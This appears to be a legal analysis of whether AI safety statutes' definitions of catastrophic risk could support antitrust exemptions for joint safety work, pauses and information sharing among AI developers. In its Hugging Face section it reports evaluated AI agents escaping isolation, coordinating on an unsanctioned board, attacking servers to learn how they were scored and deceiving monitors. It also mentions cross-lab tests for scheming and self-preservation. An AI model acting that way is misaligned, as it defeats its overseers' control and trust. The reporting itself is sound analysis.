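People who trust existing antitrust law can still use the definitions in SB 53 or the EU Code. Two developers planning a joint test of whether their models can help make nerve agents could cite SB 53's language on expert-level help with chemical weapons when they ask the Justice Department for a business review. They could use the definition to describe what the project covers and promise to discuss nothing else. If the wording proved flawed, the mistake would affect one project instead of a whole industry.

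In court, the same definition could serve as evidence of purpose, though the panelist who cited *Professional Engineers* would insist that it be used only for that. A plaintiff could also cite SB 53, which requires each large developer to manage catastrophic risk on its own, to argue that separate action was a less restrictive way to achieve the same result.

People who fear a cartel would give the definitions no role in setting antitrust limits. Even a perfect definition of catastrophic risk would not address the main allegation in *Buist*, because the plaintiffs object to who makes the decision.

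Taken literally, this position would change the rule of reason, because a judge would have to ignore one kind of evidence about purpose. In the more workable version, Congress and the agencies would write no definition of AI danger into antitrust law, and a court would treat SB 53 like any other document that helps explain what the companies were doing.

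## The definitions applied to eight kinds of joint work

Critics who reject any protected category would object to even a definition that Congress drafted well. Everyone else must first ask whether the available definitions cover the right work. A definition can leave out cooperation that would make AI safer, or protect exchanges and agreements that customers have good reason to fear. Eight kinds of joint work, some already under way, show where each error occurs.

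Suppose an antitrust rule protected joint work to assess or mitigate the danger each law defines: critical harm in SB 1047, catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and systemic risk in the EU AI Act, as the Code of Practice explains it. S. 5105 is already drafted as an antitrust exemption, so its own conditions apply. California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words, so the results for SB 53 also hold for the amended RAISE Act. No court has applied any of these definitions to work between rivals, so the results are readings of the statutory text, and a good lawyer could contest several.

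### Testing each other's released models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI checked whether the models put their developer's instructions above a user's, whether jailbreaks worked, how often the models hallucinated, and whether they schemed. Anthropic's tests included checks for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

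SB 53's definition covers only part of this work. Tests for scheming and self-preservation are relevant to whether a model evades control, and tests for misuse count if they concern weapons. The definition doesn't cover hallucination or flattery. Even the relevant tests may not show a "foreseeable and material" risk, because OpenAI said it was exploring what models tend to do, not "estimating real-world likelihoods". The companies could answer that assessing a risk has to start with looking for the behavior. SB 53 also requires a frontier model, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a deliberately small model, may not have reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations.

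SB 1047 gives a similar result, although it placed more weight on outside testing. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Most of the exercise also qualifies under the EU Code, because the tests for scheming concern loss of control and the tests for misuse concern weapons or cyberattacks.

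S. 5105 sets no minimum likelihood, and its loss-of-oversight risk expressly includes deceptive activity by a model. Its purpose test is harder to meet. Hallucination was one of the four main areas in OpenAI's half of the exercise, so it is difficult to call it an insubstantial part, and customers care about the results. A sales team could use the finding that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in the hallucination tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.

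Still, the companies published their results, and neither promised to hold anything back from the market, so a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition. The gaps in the definitions therefore matter little here. To cover the whole exercise, a drafter could protect any test of a rival's released model if the testers publish their findings.

The two companies have since discussed a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives some of the terms. The contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

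### Testing each other's unreleased models

The definitions give almost the same results for unreleased models as for released ones, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous before its launch. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from developing, using or deploying a model. S. 5105 expressly includes risks that arise during development, training and testing. Coverage under the EU AI Act is less certain, because the Act excludes some research models that a company has not yet put on the market.

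The commercial stakes are quite different when a developer spends a month with its rival's next model, because it learns how good the model is and can guess when it will launch. If the rival's model is disappointing, the developer might postpone its own launch or keep its prices up, without any agreement to do so. The definitions of critical harm, catastrophic risk and systemic risk do not distinguish this case from the 2025 tests. S. 5105 does so indirectly, by requiring recipients to have internal controls that limit other uses of what they receive.

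Felstead suggests that the 2025 exercise may have covered only released models because the companies feared regulators, and expects work on unreleased models to face more antitrust uncertainty. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed is consistent with that explanation. But even without antitrust law, a company would have an obvious reason to keep its next product away from its closest rival.

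A government tester could provide much of the benefit with less risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major American developers now give unreleased models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic could give the center its best pathogen test, which the center could run on OpenAI's next model, sending the result only to OpenAI. Researchers would lose the chance to follow up strange answers themselves, which is often how they learn the most. But the companies would share a test instead of a product, which is much easier to defend.

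### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Suppose OpenAI wants to send Anthropic and Google a technical account of how the agents got out and what its monitoring missed.

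If an antitrust rule used SB 53's term "critical safety incident", it would probably not cover this exchange. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the harm fell far short of a realized catastrophic risk. The best argument for covering it is that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and a hacking test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and a California official said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

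"Catastrophic risk" would work better because the developers would need to show only that a similar escape could foreseeably and materially contribute to a disaster, not that this break-in caused one. That claim is arguable, and probably right. The result therefore depends on which of the statute's terms a drafter borrows.

The break-in probably counts as a safety incident under SB 1047 because no user had requested it, although a lawyer might argue that it revealed an existing risk rather than increasing one. The technical account qualifies as work on systemic risk under the EU Code because it concerns both loss of control and cyber offense. It is less clear whether the break-in was a "serious incident", because the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches concerns the developer's own model and infrastructure, and the servers belonged to Hugging Face. S. 5105 covers the exchange because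 the bill includes loss of oversight even when nobody is injured.

If legislators removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" from SB 53's category for loss of control, the break-in would very likely count. A rule based on the wider term would also need to limit how much detail an account of the break-in could include, since a full account might reveal how OpenAI trains its agents and how capable its next model is.

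### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members on March 28, 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very few details about how the sharing works, so the examples here are two invented warnings.

In the first case, a user spends three weeks asking a model how to grow, dry and spread a dangerous bacterium. The developer sends the other members the user's account details and a summary of the questions. All the definitions cover work on this danger, but SB 53 and SB 1047 both exclude publicly available information. That exclusion could apply to early warnings, which are the most useful, because at that stage each question still looks innocent and the model's answers could have come from a textbook. The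 developer would have to argue that the risk lies in the expert help the user is working toward.

In the second warning, a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it writes ransomware and attacks 30 hospitals. SB 53 probably does not cover this, because the gang supervises the model. SB 1047 might, if the attacks caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, because it covered precise instructions for a series of attacks on critical infrastructure. The EU Code covers large-scale cyberattacks whoever directs them. S. 5105 covers help with an "offensive cyber weapon". It does not define the term, but it would be odd to exclude ransomware.

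SB 53 would close this gap if it listed cyberattacks as a separate source of catastrophic risk and kept the condition about human oversight only for murder, assault, extortion and theft. The gang's campaign could then qualify if the possible harm were large enough. The gap matters less while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act remains in force, because that act already protects many warnings about hackers.

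Both warnings could also hurt someone innocent. The person asking about bacteria may be a vaccine researcher, and if six companies close the same account because of one message, that researcher loses access to most of the best models in a day. A member that reads the warning and decides for itself has not joined a boycott, but a standing promise to close every account that another member flags is much closer to one, even though the danger is the same under both arrangements.

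### Joint action against distillation

Moonshot AI is one of the Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its own Kimi K3. American developers could respond together by pooling information about suspicious accounts and then agreeing to block them.

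SB 53 was not written with distillation in mind. Distillation may take something valuable, but people usually run the accounts used for it, and SB 53 covers theft only when an unsupervised model commits it. A developer would have to argue that the copy could later help someone make a weapon. The wording leaves some room for this argument because it refers to "a frontier model" in describing both the developer's activities and the disaster, without requiring them to involve the same model. But the copy would need more than 10^26 training operations to count as a frontier model, and people use distillation partly to save computing power.

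SB 1047 has a similar problem. It covered derivatives of a model, but a distilled model has its own weights and is not a copy in the bill's sense. The developer would have to show that the original model "materially enabled" whatever the distilled model did. The EU Code does not list distillation among its four specified risks, although a distilled model without safeguards could contribute to them. Coverage is arguable at best under all three texts.

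S. 5105 names distillation, but it treats sharing information about attacks differently from agreeing to block accounts. The Office of Senator Jim Banks describes the bill as allowing companies to "coordinate defensive measures", but the provision on exchanges protects only the sharing of information and assistance, and expressly does not permit boycotts. An agreement to cut off the same accounts would therefore have to qualify under the separate provision on delays, as a joint limit on the "use" of AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they acted, which is a problem when an attacker can open new accounts within minutes. They could avoid the notice requirement by sharing the list of accounts and letting each company decide which to block.

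Under the bill, an American startup that distills a large model to build a cheap spelling corrector probably creates no covered risk, even if it breaks the developer's terms of service. But its accounts may look much like Moonshot's. A list meant to protect national security could then help the largest companies shut out a small competitor, and the startup might never learn why several suppliers refused it at about the same time.

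### Research that also improves products

Much of the research that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Their methods can reveal that a model is deceiving its users, or help an engineer find out why a product keeps failing. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better.

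OpenAI concluded from the 2025 tests, for example, that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally the most robust. It thought this showed the value of reasoning for both capability and safety. It also reported that GPT-5, its next model, showed less flattery and hallucination and more resistance to misuse. A customer would count all of these as product improvements.

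Suppose two developers build a tool that detects signs of deception inside a model, and then share a method of training from human feedback that makes deception rarer. SB 53 might cover this as work to mitigate evasion of control, especially if the developers' frameworks describe how undetected deception could lead to a disaster. Without that link, the research is too general to be covered. SB 1047 raises much the same question. The argument is stronger under the EU Code, which specifies loss of control as a risk without requiring a particular number of casualties, but the developers would still have to tie their work to the most advanced capabilities.

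Under S. 5105, the danger is easy to establish, because deception makes a model harder to oversee. The exclusive-purpose test and the limit on other uses are much harder to meet, because any training method that changes a model's safety also changes its usefulness. If Congress replaced "exclusive" with "primary" and relaxed the limit on other uses to match, much of this research would qualify, but so would many commercial projects with a meaningful safety benefit.

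The definitions also place no limit on how much the developers may share. They could exchange the detection tool, then their collections of rated answers, then their complete training methods, and finally merge their research departments. Each step might reduce the risk of losing control, so a judge who considered only that risk would have no reason to forbid any of them, even the merger, which would end competition between the developers in research.

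The NCRPA is a better fit because it protects joint research whether or not it concerns a danger, and its limits apply to what the partners exchange and promise.

### Protections for suicidal and under-age users

Engadget noted that OpenAI was facing its first wrongful-death suit, over a teenager's suicide, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint tests in August 2025. Suppose four developers respond to cases like this by developing a shared test of how chatbots answer suicidal users and a shared method for estimating a user's age.

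SB 53 does not cover this work because the deaths would occur one at a time, not in a single incident that harms more than 50 people, and encouraging a suicide is not one of the listed crimes. S. 5105 does not cover it either, because none of its six risks concerns a model that responds badly to a vulnerable person while under its developer's full control.

SB 1047 came close to covering suicides encouraged by a chatbot. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it covered conduct by a lightly supervised model that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. California makes it a felony to deliberately encourage a suicide, so if a chatbot did this to enough users, the deaths could arguably amount to "mass casualties". A court would have to decide what it means for a chatbot to do something deliberately.

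The EU Code mentions damage to public mental health, and the developers could point to how many people use their models. They would still have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much weaker chatbots can also give harmful advice. If that condition were removed, Article 3 would probably cover the work. SB 53 would need a new category of harm, not just a small edit, because it requires the deaths to come from a single incident and these deaths occur separately.

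How much harm the omission does depends on what the developers want to do. Sharing a test for suicidal conversations is probably lawful already, because each company can still build whatever product it likes. But if the companies agreed not to serve users under 16, they would be promising their competitors to turn away a class of customers. Even if the policy were excellent, a court following *Professional Engineers* would not weigh the children's safety against that restraint. If all four companies want such a rule, they should ask a legislature to enact it.

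### A coordinated delay of a release

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI that could design its own successors. The essay said Anthropic expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, responds that antitrust law may stop such a plan before anyone solves the verification problem.

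The most detailed proposal comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers, once notified, pause similar models. They all resume after someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. Felstead compares four ways to arrange this:

- **Voluntary pausing:** each developer decides for itself under public pressure, so there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
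- **A contract between developers:** they promise each other to pause, and a court could well condemn this under the per se rule.
- **A shared auditor:** each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, which is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- **A legal requirement:** the law orders the pause, and obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

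Felstead also points out that a pause works only if the developers make commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

Suppose three developers pause after one of their models gives expert-level help with a pathogen. All the laws and bills cover this danger. An antitrust rule that protected any joint work to "mitigate" it would protect the pause, and the definition would not limit how long the pause lasted or which products it affected. The developers could hold back one model for two weeks while they built a filter, or every model for a year. They could even agree on a minimum price for their safest models, which Felstead gives as an example of price-fixing. They might say that the money would pay for research into pathogens.

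SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have achieved part of the pause without an agreement. A company whose model failed the test might have had to hold it back alone, while its rivals could have released models that had not failed.

S. 5105 is the only one of these texts to address the means, since it has a separate provision for delays and requires notice of their scope. It covers the three developers' promise to pause, which the House Rules Committee's June text did not clearly protect, but it doesn't require the pause to be short or limited to the model that failed. If Congress added a maximum length and required the developers to name the models affected, the bill would still cover the two-week pause but not the year-long halt.

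The provision could also cover a delay that gives the government more time. Just Security mentions earlier reports of a 90-day review period, before the administration settled on 30 days. Developers that agreed to allow 90 days could argue that their only purpose was to let officials look for covered risks. That argument would be weaker if they also agreed on who would launch first afterward.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise is harder to classify because its typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, measures a rival's progress rather than a danger. OpenAI would need to identify a separate catastrophic risk to use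 SB 53's definition, or connect the plan to a risk such as AI that improves itself to use S. 5105's. Excusing the plan under either definition would allow a large change in competition, since one leading developer would leave the market and might lend its staff and computers to another.

### Where the definitions go wrong

The table treats each definition as part of an antitrust rule. "Covered" means the work probably concerns the defined danger and, for S. 5105, also meets the bill's conditions. It does not mean that the work is lawful today.

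| Joint work | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act, with the Code | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing released models | Arguable | Arguable | Covered, except tests such as hallucination | Arguable, because of the purpose test |
| 2. Testing unreleased models | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, because of the purpose test |
| 3. Sharing details of the Hugging Face break-in | Covered | Arguable as a catastrophic risk; not covered as a critical safety incident | Covered as a systemic risk; arguable as a serious incident | Covered |
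| 4a. Warning about a biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 4b. Warning about hackers who direct a model | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5. Joint action against distillation | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Covered for foreign states; joint blocking requires notice |
| 6. Research that also improves products | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, because of the purpose test |
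| 7. Protections for suicidal or under-age users | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| 8. Coordinated delay over a pathogen risk | Covered, with no limit on the means | Covered, with no limit on the means | Covered, with no limit on the means | Covered after notice, with no limit on length |

SB 53's definitions leave out the most useful joint work, including warnings about hackers and protections for vulnerable users. Its definition of an incident also doesn't cover a break-in by hundreds of AI agents. Most of the affected exchanges still have a good chance of being found lawful under the rule of reason. For example, a developer that shares a test of how models respond to users at risk of suicide has a strong defense even without an exemption.

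The opposite error, covering too much, is more dangerous to customers because an exemption could take away their right to sue. A three-page warning about a pathogen and a year-long halt to every new model can address the same danger, and SB 53's definition covers both. The definition also doesn't distinguish between released and unreleased models, although only unreleased models reveal a rival's plans.

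Both errors occur because these definitions sort work by the harm it might prevent, while the antitrust risk depends mostly on what the companies exchange or promise. Changing a casualty threshold or adding a crime to a list would cover more safety work, but it would not distinguish sharing a filter from agreeing on a launch date. To do that, a drafter needs a separate definition of permitted conduct that states which tests, warnings and methods the companies may exchange and which decisions each must still make alone.

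## Whether a definition in a safety statute can have force in antitrust law

Even good definitions of the danger and the permitted conduct protect companies from antitrust liability only if they appear in a law that can limit the Sherman Act. Congress can limit the Act directly. A state can do so only if the state itself takes charge of the companies' conduct, which California and New York have not done.

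### State-action immunity

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California program that kept prices up by restricting how much of the crop growers could sell. Growers who agreed to do this privately would have formed a cartel. The Supreme Court upheld the program, even though more than 90 percent of the raisins left the state, because it found no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state acting as a sovereign. But it added that a state cannot give private companies immunity merely by authorizing them to violate the Act or declaring their conduct lawful.

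Under the two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies are immune from antitrust liability if the state has clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. California required wine producers and wholesalers to file resale prices, which wholesalers then had to charge. The policy was clear, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable, so the Court treated the scheme as private price-fixing and denied it immunity.

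Later cases refined the test. The state must permit the conduct but need not compel it (*Southern Motor Carriers*, 1985), and the loss of competition must be an inherent, logical or ordinary result of what the legislature authorized (*FTC v. Phoebe Putney*, 2013). The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be an active participant in the market (*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, 2015).

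SB 53 fails both parts of the *Midcal* test. It requires frameworks to address industry-consensus best practices, so a developer could argue that the Legislature expected cooperation. But companies can agree on how to run a pathogen test without agreeing to compete less. The Legislature also found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", according to the text that AGORA reproduces, which suggests that it did not mean to displace competition. SB 53 also fails to provide for supervision of joint work. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports from individual developers, but the law gives it no power to approve or veto agreements between them.

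The RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services more power. According to Davis Polk, the duties of the department's new office include receiving ownership disclosures, reviewing risk assessments and incident reports, and charging large developers for the program's running costs. These duties also concern one developer at a time. The office could not create the missing antitrust immunity by regulation, because the policy of displacing competition has to come from the state as sovereign, usually through its legislature.

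Several states have let competing hospitals merge under "certificates of public advantage", with officials monitoring the result. California could similarly let developers submit a proposed joint pause to an agency with the power to reject, shorten or end it. The developers would have antitrust immunity only if officials actually studied the plan. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), the Court denied immunity to title insurers in two states where their jointly set rates took effect unless officials objected, because the officials had barely checked the rates. A state program that copied the delay provision of S. 5105, which lets developers give notice and act without waiting for an answer, would probably fail for the same reason.

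### California's own antitrust law

California has much more freedom with the Cartwright Act, its 1907 antitrust law. The Act and SB 53 are both in the Business and Professions Code, so the Legislature could exempt joint work on a catastrophic risk by adding one sentence that refers to SB 53's definition.

That sentence would remove only claims under California law. It would not have affected *Buist v. Anthropic*, in which the subscribers sued under the Sherman Act, and New York and other states would have to amend their own antitrust statutes to offer the same protection. The protection would still have some value, because a complaint based on rivals' public statements might survive more easily under California law than under the federal standard in *Twombly*. Since January 2026, a plaintiff suing under the Cartwright Act has not had to plead facts tending to exclude the possibility that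 the companies acted independently.

### Implied immunity from federal regulation

A federal regulatory law can displace antitrust law without mentioning it. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors alleged that investment banks had jointly forced buyers of newly issued technology shares to buy more shares later at rising prices and to pay unusually high commissions. The Supreme Court held that the securities laws were clearly incompatible with the antitrust suit. It considered four things:

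- whether regulators had authority to supervise the conduct;
- whether they used that authority;
- whether securities law and antitrust law could impose conflicting requirements;
- whether the conduct was central to the market that the securities laws regulate.

The Court also worried that juries would confuse unlawful coordination with the coordination that issuing shares requires. AI developers could make a similar argument about joint testing if a federal agency supervised it closely.

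State law cannot supply this kind of immunity, because the doctrine infers that Congress limited its own antitrust law by passing a regulatory law. California cannot repeal part of the Sherman Act, expressly or by implication, and federal law prevails if the two conflict. Congress can also rule out the inference by preserving antitrust law in the regulatory statute, as the Court held it had done for telecommunications in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

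The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bring federal regulation somewhat closer to joint pauses. Its July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A court would be unlikely to punish a company for obeying such an order, but the order would be addressed to that company and would not approve an agreement with its rivals.

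The July text might even make a government-brokered pause harder. It makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between developers. If an official bypassed the order procedure and persuaded three companies to pause together, the companies would struggle to argue that the official's involvement was lawful federal supervision.

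### Fixed and moving references

Congress could use California's definition in a federal exemption by incorporating it by reference. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described the usual presumption that a law citing a specific section adopts that section's wording as it stood when the law was enacted, while a law referring generally to a body of law follows later changes to it. An exemption for a catastrophic risk "as defined in section 22757.11" would therefore probably not follow California's later amendments unless Congress added words such as "as amended".

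Congress can use moving references to state law, which incorporate later changes to that law. The Assimilative Crimes Act, for example, applies a state's current criminal law on military bases and other federal land in the state. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958).

New York's amendments show how each kind of reference can go wrong. If Congress had borrowed "critical harm" from the RAISE Act in January 2026 through a fixed reference, antitrust courts would still be applying a threshold of 100 casualties long after New York had dropped it. Under a moving reference, the definition would disappear when the amendments took effect in January 2027, and two developers halfway through a joint project would have to argue that "catastrophic risk" had replaced it. Congress could reduce the disruption by protecting existing projects for a year after any change.

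Cross-references can also be wrong. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer by a computing threshold in "subsection (l)" of its definitions section, but the definitions are numbered and the threshold is in paragraph 12. A judge would probably read "(l)" as paragraph 12, since L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, but a plaintiff seeking treble damages might force the judge to rule on the question.

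Adopting a definition by reference also leaves some questions about its meaning open. For example, states define the crimes on SB 53's list differently, so a federal exemption that copied the list would have to specify whose criminal law applies.

### Who can revise each term

If Congress used a moving reference, whoever could amend the source could change federal antitrust law. In California, only the Legislature could do this. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The recommendations, first due by January 1, 2027, do not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

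Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 as hard to update. When the department makes its recommendations, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered, so the recommendations could at least make the law's coverage easier to prove in court.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority of New York's office as broad. The office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act after public notice and comment, but it cannot rewrite the statute's definitions. It could perhaps issue a rule on whether 400,000 related frauds are a "single incident". The same words might then mean different things in New York and California, and Congress would have to choose between the two meanings.

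The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold and the designation criteria in Annex XIII, but the European Parliament or the Council can block a change. The Commission cannot change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3, which the Parliament and the Council would have to amend through ordinary legislation.

| Law or bill | Who can change its size or computing thresholds | Who can change its definition of the danger |
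|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations | The Legislature |
| Amended RAISE Act | The Legislature | The Legislature; the state office can issue rules implementing it |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for the compute threshold | The Parliament and the Council |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise them | Congress |
| S. 5105 | It has none | Congress |

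The FRONTIER Act would let the official raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations in its definition of a frontier model, but not lower it. If an antitrust exemption relied on that definition, raising the threshold would remove protection from joint work on models below the new figure. The official also could not extend protection to joint work on a smaller, more efficient model that proved dangerous.

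### Preemption and the federal safety bills

A state definition would be less reliable for antitrust law to borrow if Congress preempted the law containing it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, including on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or compel speech, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order does not itself override those laws. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws.

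Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have extended the 2015 cybersecurity law, which gives antitrust protection for sharing information. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Its preemption clause had no end date but covered only transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk.

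The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. However, the clause bars only "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties already in force are not new.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in early December that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor two rivals, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. None of the three is law, so SB 53 remains in force. If a later federal law preempted it, the definition of catastrophic risk might stay in California's code with few duties attached. Congress could still borrow the definition, but developers would no longer organize their work around California's version.

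The July text of the FRONTIER Act fixes several gaps in SB 53. It keeps the casualty and damage thresholds and the single-incident requirement. But it adds cyber weapons to the listed weapons and covers any assistance that "is not publicly available", whether or not it is at expert level. Two developers that wanted to test how much their models help human hackers would have a much better claim to be working on a catastrophic risk than under SB 53.

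The definition of a critical safety incident changes more. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model both qualify even if nobody is hurt. The escape of OpenAI's models before the attack on Hugging Face would very likely count, although the text does not define "loss of control". An antitrust rule based on this definition would cover the incident reports that developers most need to exchange.

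With a federal definition, Congress would not have to choose between California's reading and New York's, and it could amend the safety law and the antitrust rule together. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a uniform national standard as a main purpose of the bill. A drafter would still need to define permitted conduct separately.

State antitrust suits would also remain possible, because the July text preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, including the Cartwright Act. S. 5105 deals with this better because it uses the 2015 cybersecurity law's definition of "antitrust laws", which includes state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones. An exemption using that definition would protect a joint project from claims under both the Cartwright Act and the Sherman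 Act.

### European competition law

The EU AI Act does not exempt joint safety work from competition law. Recital 45 of its preamble says that the Act does not affect practices that competition law prohibits. Article 74 requires the national authorities that monitor AI systems to report each year any information that might interest competition enforcers. A company's safety paperwork could therefore help start a competition case.

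In *Commission and France v. Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that EU competition rules do not apply if national legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. Article 55 of the AI Act is a weak excuse for an agreement between rivals because it requires each provider to assess and mitigate its own model's risks, which a provider can do without such an agreement. The Code of Practice is a weaker excuse still because it is voluntary.

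A developer might have a stronger argument under *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, and the Court accepted the restriction because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. The ruling goes further than *Professional Engineers*, since the Court let a public interest other than competition justify a restriction. A standards body could use a similar argument to defend a common rule for pathogen tests.

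A joint pause would be much harder to defend on this basis. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court held that the *Wouters* approach does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An agreement between rivals to stop developing their products looks like one of these, whatever their reasons.

That leaves Article 101(3), under which an agreement's restrictions must be indispensable to its benefits. The AI Act might make this harder for developers to show. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies that the law already requires to meet a specific environmental or social goal generally cannot call a restrictive agreement indispensable to that goal, because the legislature expects each of them to meet it alone. They may still be able to show that cooperation is cheaper. The Commission could easily reason the same way about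 Article 55. Two developers would then need to show, for example, that a shared test finds dangers that separate tests miss.

### Deciding whether a project qualifies

If Congress passed an exemption, federal judges would interpret it, and juries might decide disputed facts. S. 5105 would require developers to prove that they qualify. The Justice Department's interpretation would carry some weight but would not bind a judge, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to interpret federal statutes for themselves. Under a safe harbor, agency staff would review the project first, but a court would assess it anew if a customer sued. In Europe, companies assess their own agreements, and the Commission, a national authority or a court can later disagree.

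Much of the best evidence would be in safety filings that the public cannot see. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from its public records law, so a private plaintiff would have to seek them from the developer in litigation. Federal antitrust enforcers may get these filings more easily. SB 53 lets California officials send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, though it does not mention the risk summaries. New York's office may share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, according to Davis Polk.

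None of these filings establishes that a risk is catastrophic. SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to certify a developer's assessment, so a judge might have to choose between the developers' experts and the plaintiff's. The most persuasive evidence would probably be the developers' records from before the project began, such as a failed test, a framework listing the danger, or an engineer's request for help from a rival. Release schedules and sales forecasts from the same weeks could undermine that evidence.

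The FRONTIER Act would produce more independent evidence. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organizations that are independent of the AI industry. If one of these organizations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. Three developers defending a joint pause could cite that finding as strong evidence of danger from the model it named. They would need other evidence to explain why the two developers whose models it did not name had also stopped work.
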